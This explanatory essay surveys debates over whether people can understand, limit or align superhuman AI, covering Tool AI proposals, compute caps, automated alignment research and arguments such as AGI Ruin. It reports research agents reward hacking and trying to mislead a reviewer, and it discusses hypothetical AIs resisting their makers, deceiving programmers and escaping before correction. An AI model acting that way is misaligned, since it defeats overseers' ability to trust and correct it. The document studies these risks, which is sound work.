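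Different people can also hold different simplifications. Nobody understands every part of an airliner. One team knows the engines and another the wings, and each relies on a short description of what the other's part does. This is possible because the parts affect each other in a limited number of known ways. If a system's behaviour depended on all its parts at once and had no shorter description, teams could not divide it up, and the saying might well be true of it.

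Whether the brain is like that is an empirical question. *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, in the magazine Nautilus, describes a field whose data sets have grown faster than its understanding. Neuroscientists can identify regions that produce movements and emotions, but do not know how the regions interact to produce behaviour. That could be because the brain is impossible to understand, or because neuroscience is still young. The saying is wrong as a general law, but nobody knows yet whether it is true of brains.

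### The 2022 dispute over whether humans are stupid

In 2022, members of an online forum argued over whether people would be to a superintelligent machine what ants are to people. The member who began the dispute argued that they would not, because evolution had produced a "universal learner" somewhere between honeybees and humans, and no further change of kind lies ahead. A machine might think faster or have more working memory, he said, but people can write down whatever they can't hold in mind. He conceded that an ant's brain may also be a universal computer in the technical sense, but said that nobody can teach an ant to run arbitrary programs, while people worked out how to run them for themselves.

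Another member asked whether this was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then of 80, then of 90. If universality is all or nothing and only some people have it, then some score must mark the boundary. It would be odd if ten points decided whether a person could understand anything at that boundary, but only how quickly above it. If there is no boundary, universality may come in degrees, and a machine could have more of it than the most intelligent person. Deutsch avoids the question by holding that people differ in what they know and not in intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with how much people with the same schooling differ in what they manage to learn.

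The members also disagreed about chimpanzees. The member who began the dispute held that people differ from chimpanzees in kind, because people solve problems that chimpanzees never would. One reply was that a chimpanzee's brain may be just as universal, and that short lives, limited working memory and a shortage of patient teachers keep chimpanzees from learning mathematics. On that account, people pulled ahead mainly because they cooperate readily and can build up a culture. Another member suggested that a chimpanzee could have made the same argument about ants shortly before humans took over the world. The chimpanzee would have been wrong to conclude that nothing higher was possible. This doesn't show that people are wrong to conclude the same, but it makes their failure to imagine a higher kind of mind poor evidence that none is possible.

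Several members accepted that people are universal learners but did not think it mattered much. They argued that a machine that was expert in every field and could work on millions of tasks in parallel would have an enormous advantage, even if people could eventually follow each step of its reasoning. One compared people's position to that of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could have learned the chemistry, but he would not have understood what was happening at the time.

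The member who began the dispute eventually granted that a machine might solve problems in a reasonable time that would take human scientists centuries. He still expected extra speed to help only a little, because the work many useful problems require grows exponentially. In chess, for example, if each position has thirty legal moves, searching a million times faster lets a machine look only about four half-moves further ahead, since 30⁴ is 810,000. But against an otherwise equal opponent, looking four half-moves further ahead would usually be enough to win.

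### General intelligence as all or nothing

Someone can accept that general intelligence is all or nothing and still expect machines to far surpass people. A longer essay on the same forum argues that a mind is generally intelligent if it can build a model of any situation, however new or abstract, and plan with that model. A mind either has this ability or lacks it, just as a computer is either universal or not, but minds that have it may still differ greatly in speed and memory. If developers have already given a machine far more computing power than it needs, it could overtake people almost as soon as it becomes generally intelligent.

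Critics answered that universality is very easy to achieve in computers. Engineers did it decades ago and have combined universal computers with planning programs in many ways, without producing anything like a human mind. Critics also suggested that steep growth could look like a threshold. One illustrated this with the sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + …, which equals *a*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is between 0 and 1. The total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when it is 0.8 and 10*a* when it is 0.9, and it grows without limit once *r* reaches 1. If intelligence works like this, most of the growth is gradual, but a small improvement when *r* is already close to 1 makes a huge difference.

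Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, denies that people have general intelligence. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, so people don't qualify if there is even one thing that another agent can learn and they can't. Programs can already estimate what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and tell someone's age and sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. He doubts that unaided people could learn to do any of these.

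He also cites a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun is sure that if a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, the patient would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. The brain's visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learning program that connects every input to every unit in its next layer does not rely on this, so it would learn equally well from either order.

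These examples show that human abilities are specialized, but they count against Deutsch's view only if being unable to do something means being unable to understand it. People built a program that can tell a person's age from the back of the eye, though they can't do this themselves. LeCun's patient could use instruments and a computer to work out the new order of the fibres.

Yampolskiy's other test is harder for Deutsch to answer. By this test, no individual can learn a task if learning it at an average person's speed would take more than 120 years, a generous lifespan. A fast enough computer might still learn it in seconds.

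### Understanding by a deadline

Deutsch's claim doesn't limit how long understanding may take, but designers have limited time. Let *U(h, t)* be the highest level of machine that human makers can fully understand within a time *t*. Deutsch can be right that *U(h, t)* has no ceiling as *t* increases, even if it stays well below the level of machine people can build for any *t* that a laboratory is likely to have. A designer who must decide this year whether to release a machine can't use an idea that would take people a thousand years to grasp.

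More designers would help only as far as they could divide the work. If understanding a machine took one person a thousand years, a thousand people could do it in a year only if none of them had to wait for another's result. Computers would help too, and Deutsch relies on them. But if a computer produces an explanation that nobody has time to check, its users have to trust it.

The dispute between Deutsch and McGinn affects whether it is worth delaying a machine so that its designers can try to understand it. If humans are incapable of understanding how the machine works, no delay will help. If Deutsch is right, its designers could eventually understand it, and a delay would be useful to the extent that they spent it trying.

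## The view that limited AI is easier and enough

Designers who cannot understand a superhuman machine in time can choose not to build one. Some people would therefore keep AI narrow, or at or below the human level. They make three claims: limited AI is easier to build than AI that is superhuman in nearly all domains, people can stop development there, and limited AI would give people most of what they want. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, limited AI could be easy to build, but rivalry between companies and countries could make it impossible to stop there.

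### What limited AI takes to build

The best evidence that limited AI takes less computation comes from narrow systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares two systems in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025 version). Training GPT-4, a general language model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 2 × 10²⁰, or a hundred-thousandth as many. Aguirre thinks developers could probably build similar systems for nearly any well-defined task by constructing a score for the task and training a system to raise it.

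If developers have an extendible method, meaning one that can take general systems past the human level with more spending, they can also spend less and stop at the human level.

But narrow systems take less effort to build only if people want a few things done. The computation used to train GPT-4 could train 100,000 systems like AlphaFold, but each would need its own data, engineers and way of scoring results. GPT-4 learned many abilities from the single task of predicting text, because predicting text well requires many of them. For someone who wants help with all kinds of office work, a general system may well be cheaper.

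Human experience is also a poor guide to which tasks a limited machine could do. In the 1980s Moravec pointed out that computers did well at things people find hard, such as checkers and the questions on intelligence tests, and badly at seeing and moving, which a one-year-old can do. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do them without noticing the work involved, while abstract reasoning is recent and still feels like an effort. Aguirre notes, for example, that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive itself reliably enough to be safe, even though driving looks like a narrow task and most teenagers can learn it.

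Training also does not stop at the human level by itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given the rules but no human games to study. It passed the human level without a pause because its score depended only on whether it won, and its opponent improved as it did. Anyone who wanted a player of human strength would have had to decide when to stop the training.

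Go is an unusually favourable case, since a computer can generate as many practice games as needed and always determine who won. A model that learns from human writing is more likely to improve slowly once it nears the writers' level, though later training against other scores can take it further. Less training does cost less, but developers who want a human-level machine still have to find that level and keep the machine there.

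### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, by Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy, proposes keeping a general AI system at or below the ability of an average person by limiting its hardware and building human weaknesses into its software.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy start with storage. A brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ connections between its neurons, so at one bit per connection it stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits. They estimate that matching this would cost $50,000, but they seem to have confused bits with bytes. At the price they cite, five cents a gigabyte, it would cost about $6,250. They recommend allowing the machine much less storage than a brain has, and consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe. The compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes, and a machine with constant access to it would have an advantage over any person.

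They would also slow the machine down. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so the machine's working memory would contain two or three pointers to items in its long-term memory. It would take a tenth of a second to process a complex image, as people do. Its decisions would follow Hick's law, so each doubling of the number of equally likely options would add the same delay.

These limits apply to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, which does what a person can do but faster. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the limits do not rule out quality superintelligence, which thinks better at the same speed. Even a machine that performs fewer operations per second than a brain could outperform it, because evolution may not have found the most efficient way to use those operations.

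They suggest limiting the quality of the machine's thinking by giving it human biases, and they list fourteen. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long their plans will take, would prevent it from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness would make it use objects only in the usual ways, so it would not hack anything. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave the same whether or not anyone was watching.

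This is the weakest part of the proposal. Some people carry out coups and break into computers despite having all these biases. Several of the biases help only if the machine already has good aims. Conservatism, for example, would preserve its initial values whatever they were. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves advise caution, because biases can also cause irrational behaviour. They expect a machine of human ability to be unable to talk people into changing its code, but confidence tricksters with only human ability persuade people to act against their own interests.

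Specifying human limits in full is also at least as hard as passing the Turing test. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call that test "AI-complete" because people can pass it and an examiner can pose any other problem people can solve as a question. A developer who wanted to keep a machine at exactly the human level would therefore first need to solve both human-level AI and the psychology of human error.

A rough ceiling avoids this, because it only has to be low enough. But a ceiling low enough to be safe may be too low for the AI to be useful. A language model with a trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, a hundred times what Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow. They concede that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy constraints. They also concede that their design assumes developers will reach general AI by imitating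 the brain with neural networks, and that it offers no path to a safe superintelligence.

### What "limited" means when abilities are uneven

Even a perfect account of human ability would not settle which machines count as limited. If a limited machine is one that is no better than humans at any task, a pocket calculator is not limited, because it is superhuman at arithmetic. If a limited machine is one whose ability, averaged over all tasks, is no higher than a human's, then a machine could be far better than anyone at writing computer viruses and still count as limited because it is bad enough at other tasks. Moravec's paradox suggests that real machines will be uneven in this way.

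A ceiling on dangerous abilities alone would make more sense, but a single weakness can hide how close a machine is to exceeding it. Suppose a task has twenty steps, and a machine succeeds at nineteen of them 99.9% of the time and at the other 5% of the time. It will complete the task about 5% of the time, and testers may reasonably call it limited. If a small update makes it as reliable at the weak step as it already was at the others, it will complete the task about 98% of the time.

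Aguirre rates AI systems on three properties rather than against a human level, since people differ too much for there to be one. The properties are autonomy (how far a system can act without a person involved), generality (the breadth of tasks it can do), and intelligence (how well it does them). He writes that only people currently combine high levels of all three, and he wants developers to avoid building systems that do. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but narrow, and it takes no actions. A self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre does not count it as strong in autonomy or intelligence.

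Aguirre calls the systems that remain "Tool AI". They could be quite powerful, but people would make the important decisions, and any system that acted by itself would need guaranteed limits on what it could do. A guarantee, for Aguirre, is a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers give for aircraft. The strongest kind would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do so for long ones. Developers could also combine tools into larger systems whose parts communicate in ways people can follow.

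### Stopping there

Aguirre's rules are stricter for systems that have more of the three properties. A "safety case" in the table is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on its use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
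| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| (Any system over a computing cap) | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems cause even if nobody was at fault. Aguirre hopes companies would then avoid building such systems until they could show the systems were safe.

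The computing caps are a backstop against superintelligence. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, unless governments agreed to raise the caps. When Aguirre wrote, the leading models had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train.

His best argument that people could enforce this concerns the hardware. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The rules could also be built into the chips. A chip might run only while it received a licence signal, or connect only to other chips on an approved list. A regulator could also check a chip's location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a message within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

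The cap on running speed shows that computation is only a loose measure of ability. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second to produce text at human speed, so the cap would let it run ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. But o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, probably needed around 10²⁰ operations per second to match people's speed on a set of abstract puzzles, so the same cap would hold it to roughly human speed.

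The caps would also weaken with time, as Aguirre admits. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this held for the most capable systems, the computation they need would fall by a factor of about 98 in five years. A developer who stayed just under the cap in 2030 could then build a system that would have taken about 10²⁹ operations in 2025. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to regulate much smaller and more common computers.

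It may also be hard to keep the three properties apart. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others. Developers can turn a language model into an agent with a fairly simple program that passes its outputs to other software and returns the results to the model. A rule that permits general, capable systems as long as they are passive therefore depends on nobody writing such a program.

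All of this requires governments to want to stop, and Aguirre says that at least China and the United States must each decide to. The cadets and staff Chalmers spoke to at West Point expected governments to continue. Aguirre replies that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But no army seems to have wanted them very much, and he concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. His plan shows that stopping is technically possible for some years, which is more than many people assume, but it can't make governments want to stop.

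### Whether limited AI would be enough

Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping. In his view, physics already has physicists and medicine has doctors, so these fields need better tools. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that language models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if companies simply learned to use them well. Aguirre also favors waiting because people can build superhuman AI later if they turn out to need it, once they know how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

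He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but it seems larger than he allows. He says that almost everyone would still benefit after a wait, but roughly 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would come too late for some 600 million. No one knows how many of them faster AI would have saved, and whether the delay is justified depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

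Limited AI might also be enough if it could work out how to align more capable systems. People could pause development while it did the research, then continue.

### Handing alignment research to limited AI

In 2025 two members of an online forum disagreed about whether this could work. One had described a thought experiment about AIs that outdo the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that are aligned well enough for people to hand the work over to them. The other wrote an essay arguing that the idea was confused. Its argument about capability runs roughly as follows:

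1. Any AI that can solve alignment must be extremely capable, perhaps capable enough to take over the world.
2. It will understand its own goals, because following human instructions means constantly weighing conflicting aims, and because its job is to study what motivates AIs.
3. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI the right goals, so it will discover that its goals differ from those of its makers.
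4. It will then have no reason to help them, and may be able to resist.

The essay estimated about a 60% chance that such abilities would be enough for a takeover, and a chance of over 90% that an AI able to solve alignment would be able to ask why it should do so. It said there might be a level at which an AI could do the research but could not rebel, but developers would find that level hard to hit and would probably go straight past it.

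The other member replied beneath the essay that he had never counted on AIs failing to notice that they were misaligned. He expected people to get useful work out of misaligned AIs by keeping them under control, though he agreed that AIs too weak to rebel could not take over safety research entirely. For that, he wanted AIs only slightly more capable than the best human experts, which he thought would be much easier to align than something wildly superhuman. They would only need to pursue the intended aims reliably while doing safety research, including on tasks that people find hard to check, and would not need to share all human values.

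The essay's author replied that if developers could give a powerful AI the right goals, they would not need it to solve alignment. But a method might work on a system slightly above the human level and fail on one far beyond it. He doubted that any such method exists, since nobody can engineer specific goals into even weak AIs. How much intelligence alignment requires is a separate dispute, but this one depends partly on treating "solving alignment" as a single task. If people can divide the research into pieces, an AI needs much less ability to help with one piece than to do the whole. Better monitoring and fewer permissions would also raise the ability an AI needs to rebel, widening the gap between that and the ability it needs to help.

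### The experiment of August 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how much of this work AI can already do. The paper came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

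They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- giving in to disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a faulty measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

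For each of these, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small language model, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, to stop behaving that way. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or examples from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

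Chen and colleagues measured each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each test, (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*). A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 achieved 75% of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Shares of 90%, 90% and 0% therefore have a geometric mean of zero, although their ordinary average is 60%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

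The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did well in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations. This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour rather than only exploiting particular tests.

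The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over six of them. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

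Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warns that future models may reveal their intentions less readily in their written reasoning.

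They also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on an index of general capability, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 optimized for the same audit used in the comparison.

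Aguirre thinks a chain of such steps cannot work. He compares it to a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who will do what the fern wants only as far as he happens to care about ferns. Unlike the first-grader, Sonnet 5 could retrain its successor instead of just leaving it instructions. Even so, if each step had a 95% chance of preserving the original aims, ten steps would preserve them only about 60% of the time.

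The ten failures leave out much of what the forum members were arguing about. All ten are known behaviours with existing tests. The deception test, for example, checks whether a model under pressure says something it knows to be false, not whether it is patiently hiding a plan. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no test, so an agent would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only during days of independent work, and observing them reliably could take many long runs, which would slow the research. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also left out research that is hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not say. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the mistakes remaining in such work will tend to be those human reviewers are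 least likely to catch.

So the experiment supports the claim that AI can do useful pieces of alignment research, but it does not test whether AI could do all of it. The AI used also may not count as limited, because agents that choose their own methods, write code and run experiments for two days come close to combining the three properties Aguirre wants to keep apart.

An earlier study by Anthropic concluded that designing evaluations was replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve methods of evaluation too. That would help, but it would also give the agents a part in setting the standard by which people judge their work. Researchers at Arcadia Impact found in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that agents often misunderstood the spirit of a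 task even when humans had written the measures. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and the people who read them often got the wrong impression of what the agents had done.

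## The view that alignment takes more intelligence than building AI

Whether limited AI could do alignment research depends partly on how much intelligence the research takes. Some people think it takes more than building AI does, so people may be intelligent enough to build a powerful machine but not to align it. Let *A(x)* be the highest level of machine that makers of level *x* can align. On this view, *A(h)* is lower than *B(h)*, the highest level people can build. The view differs slightly from the limited-designer argument, which concerns what people can understand or check. People might align a machine without understanding it, or understand one well enough to see that its aims are wrong but not know how to change them.

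A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (September 2025) thought that starting to make progress on alignment takes significantly more brainpower than starting to make progress toward general AI, mainly because the feedback is so much worse. Researchers who change a training method can soon measure whether the model predicts text better or solves more problems. They can't measure in the same way whether a machine will keep pursuing an aim as it becomes much more intelligent, because the more intelligent machine doesn't exist yet. Progress in capability also seems to speed up when companies spend more on it, but the commenter saw little or no sign of this in alignment.

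This contrast is overstated for failures that people already know how to test. In the August 2026 experiment with automated researchers, the agents had a score for each of ten failures and improved all ten scores. But none of the scores measured whether an AI's aims change later, which was the commenter's worry.

The commenter also cited personal experience: "I'm too dumb to even really get started." More intelligent colleagues seemed to be failing too, and just getting past wrong preconceptions apparently took years. The commenter did not expect this to persuade others much, and it shouldn't, because a handful of people could fail in the same way at a problem that needs a different approach or a thousand more people instead of more intelligence.

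### Hard for a person and hard for a society

Another reader agreed that alignment probably requires more intelligence than building AI, but thought this was only weak evidence of how hard alignment is for a society. Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably needed more intelligence for their discoveries than engineers needed to help invent decent steam engines or rockets. Yet the engines and rockets took more person-hours, and probably more frustration and personal risk. Maxwell could work out his equations of electromagnetism largely by himself, while the Apollo program employed some 400,000 people at its peak.

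A problem can therefore be hard because one of its steps takes rare ability, or because it takes a lot of work. Money helps much more with the second kind. The first commenter accepted the distinction and guessed that alignment is hard in both ways.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment* tries to measure the work in person-years, and concludes that making AI safe seems harder than developing steam engines was, but probably less hard than the Apollo program. It guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work. If so, their cumulative effort has to grow fivefold to tenfold, which would take about five to seven years if it doubles every two years. The post still concludes that the field is not on track to finish in time, and proposes more than doubling its rate of growth.

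A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* objected that a person-year of research achieves more now than in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and learn of each other's results sooner. This makes the estimate look pessimistic. But the estimate doesn't refute the claim about a threshold, because we can't tell from person-years whether some step needs an insight that nobody working on the problem can have.

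The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that alignment takes more intelligence than building AI. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, nearly all progress in training neural networks has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and alignment will probably progress the same way. If it does, it will need many competent experimenters more than a few geniuses. However, experimenters must be able to tell when a trick has worked, so the problem of getting feedback remains.

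### *AGI Ruin* and the first critical try

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known argument that people will fail at alignment. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he does not claim that it is beyond human intelligence. He also thinks that with a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

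Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a small component of neural networks, the function that each unit applies to its input. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. During training, the signal used to adjust each layer is multiplied by this slope at every layer it passes through. After ten layers, the slopes alone shrink it to at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth of its original size. The function that replaced the sigmoid, max(*x*, 0), avoids this problem because its slope is 1 for any positive input. It is simpler than the sigmoid, but researchers took decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the first attempts at aligning a powerful machine to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids.

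He also sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carries out some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument that people will not meet even this standard runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot align a dangerous machine by letting it act, seeing whether it kills or deceives them, and correcting it. They have to do the training on weaker systems that are safe to run.
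2. The methods must then work on a machine far abler than the ones they were tested on.
3. Some problems will appear only in the abler machine. An AI has no occasion to act on a plan to overthrow its makers until it expects the plan to succeed.
4. Capability will carry over to new situations better than alignment does.
5. So the first machine able to kill everyone will probably be misaligned, and nobody will be left to try again.

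Much of the argument depends on step 4. When a machine has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it. But an aim can produce the right behaviour in every training case and still be wrong. Suppose trainers reward a machine's answers only on questions they can check. A machine that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to say what the trainers expect may then get the same score, so training doesn't favour the first. Their answers differ later, on questions the trainers can't check.

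Yudkowsky cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and for a long time people's desires served that end fairly well. Then people developed technology quickly and invented contraception, without ever having acquired a general wish to spread their genes. He expects that a rapid gain in an AI's capability would break many safeguards at about the same time.

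He concedes that developers could try to produce the later problems early, in weaker systems, and practise on them. They would have to foresee the problems and produce them in a form where the solutions would still work on the more capable system. He guesses that around half of the problems would first appear after an AI starts deliberately deceiving its programmers. He bases this figure on assuming ignorance about the order in which the problems will appear, and it shouldn't carry much weight.

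*AGI Ruin* therefore differs from the threshold claim. A society could be intelligent enough to solve alignment eventually and still fail because it has too little time and only one chance at the critical step. Yudkowsky thinks either constraint would be very dangerous by itself. He expects the time to be short because he thinks five other developers will be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can.

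### Ordinary problems without retries

A more recent essay argues that alignment would be dangerous even if it were only an ordinary engineering problem. It responds to a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, on which steam engines are one of the easier levels. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had written that developers are at the easy end of this scale if they only need to train away easily detected faults, and that he did not expect them to fail there.

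The essay's reply is an example from the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and reportedly drove into a wall. In the essay's hypothetical, someone builds such a vehicle in 1765, knowing about pumps but not brakes, and any mistake would be fatal. The problem is no harder than Cugnot's, but he could have fixed his vehicle after the crash.

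If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and failures are harmless, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. If the first failure is fatal, the chance stays at 20%. In practice, people also learn from earlier attempts, so losing the ability to retry lowers the chance of success even more.

In the essay's main scenario, a developer finds and fixes the faults in an AI that is not quite dangerous, then uses the same methods to build a superintelligence. The methods fail for reasons that a little tinkering would fix, but the new machine passes the tests and escapes before anyone can correct it. In another scenario, the developer knows how to align the machine but skips the work because a competitor is close behind. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, the writer puts the chance of extinction through misalignment at about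 10%, an estimate he calls off-the-cuff.

The analogy assumes that the first serious failure would be fatal. Critics of Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* deny this. One expects many failures that people can survive and learn from, as engineers learn from collapsed bridges. The same critic doubts that any one model could suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are expensive and improve gradually during training. The number of retries people get therefore depends on the size of the jump from the last machine that could not take over to the first that could.

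### Raising human intelligence first

If alignment takes more intelligence than people have, one remedy is to make people more intelligent. Yudkowsky has proposed that people stop trying to work out alignment themselves and produce "augmented" humans who could do it. The Berkeley Genomics Project raises money for work on increasing human intelligence. Its most discussed method is reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction. Augmenting people is attractive because they would presumably still have human values, whereas an AI doing the research would have to be aligned before anyone could trust its work.

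The simplest form of reprogenetics is embryo selection. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilization, a laboratory estimates each embryo's genetic potential, and the couple uses the one with the highest estimate. The expected gain over an average embryo is

*gain* = *i* × *s* × *r*,

where *s* is the genetic spread among the couple's embryos, *r* is how well the estimates correlate with the true genetic values, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of the group exceeds the average. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom took a spread of 7.5 IQ points, so ten embryos with very accurate estimates would give a gain of about 11.5 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that the technology of that time would give only about 2.5 points.

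Choosing from a thousand embryos raises Shulman and Bostrom's figure to only about 24 points. Larger gains would require editing many genes at once, or selecting repeatedly over several generations of cells in a laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into human eggs and sperm. Both methods are still experimental. Geneticists estimate the effects of genes from people within the normal range, and nobody knows whether those effects would keep adding up far beyond it or how they would affect health.

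Even if the methods worked tomorrow, the children would have to grow up, and a child born in 2028 won't turn 25 until 2053. A commenter on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* said that funders had declined to support reprogenetics because general AI would arrive too soon for it to matter, but replied that this depends on the odds. If general AI has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, the work has a 10% chance of being in time. If the chance is only 40%, the work is six times as likely to be in time. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but it would mean changing a brain that has already developed.

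More intelligent people would also be better at building AI. The commenter who proposed the threshold thinks alignment would still gain more, because few people now meet its higher threshold. For example, if progress on AI takes someone 3 standard deviations above today's average and progress on alignment takes someone 4 above it, then on a normal distribution about 1 person in 740 meets the first threshold and 1 in 31,600 meets the second. If everyone's ability rose by one standard deviation, the first group would grow about 17-fold and the second about 43-fold.

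That alone doesn't make the world safer. There would still be about 17 times as many people able to build AI, and the danger remains as long as *B* is greater than *A* and someone is willing to build up to *B*. Whether more intelligent people would hold back depends on their judgment. The commenter argued that acting wisely takes more thought than acting unwisely, that people generally want to do good, and that more intelligent leaders would grasp arguments about the risk more easily. A critic replied that the leaders of AI companies were already considerably more intelligent than the critic but reasoned worse about the risk. The commenter conceded that this particular reason was not very strong.

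Others in the discussion doubted that enhanced people would be intelligent enough, or that alignment has a solution at all. In a separate exchange, a critic asked Yudkowsky's supporters how the augmented humans would align an AI. Nobody can say how much intelligence the work would take unless someone can describe it. Raising human intelligence might be worthwhile as a long-term precaution, especially if AI development slows, but it can't be the main plan for anyone who expects superhuman AI within about twenty years.

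### The case that people can do it

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI could permanently disempower humanity, and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that Yudkowsky goes from this to the much stronger claim that people can't learn from experiments and failures before that try. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and test whether they can explain what a network is doing. Christiano thinks the problem is harder mostly for institutions, because developers aren't forced to solve it early, and their products can work in the meantime.

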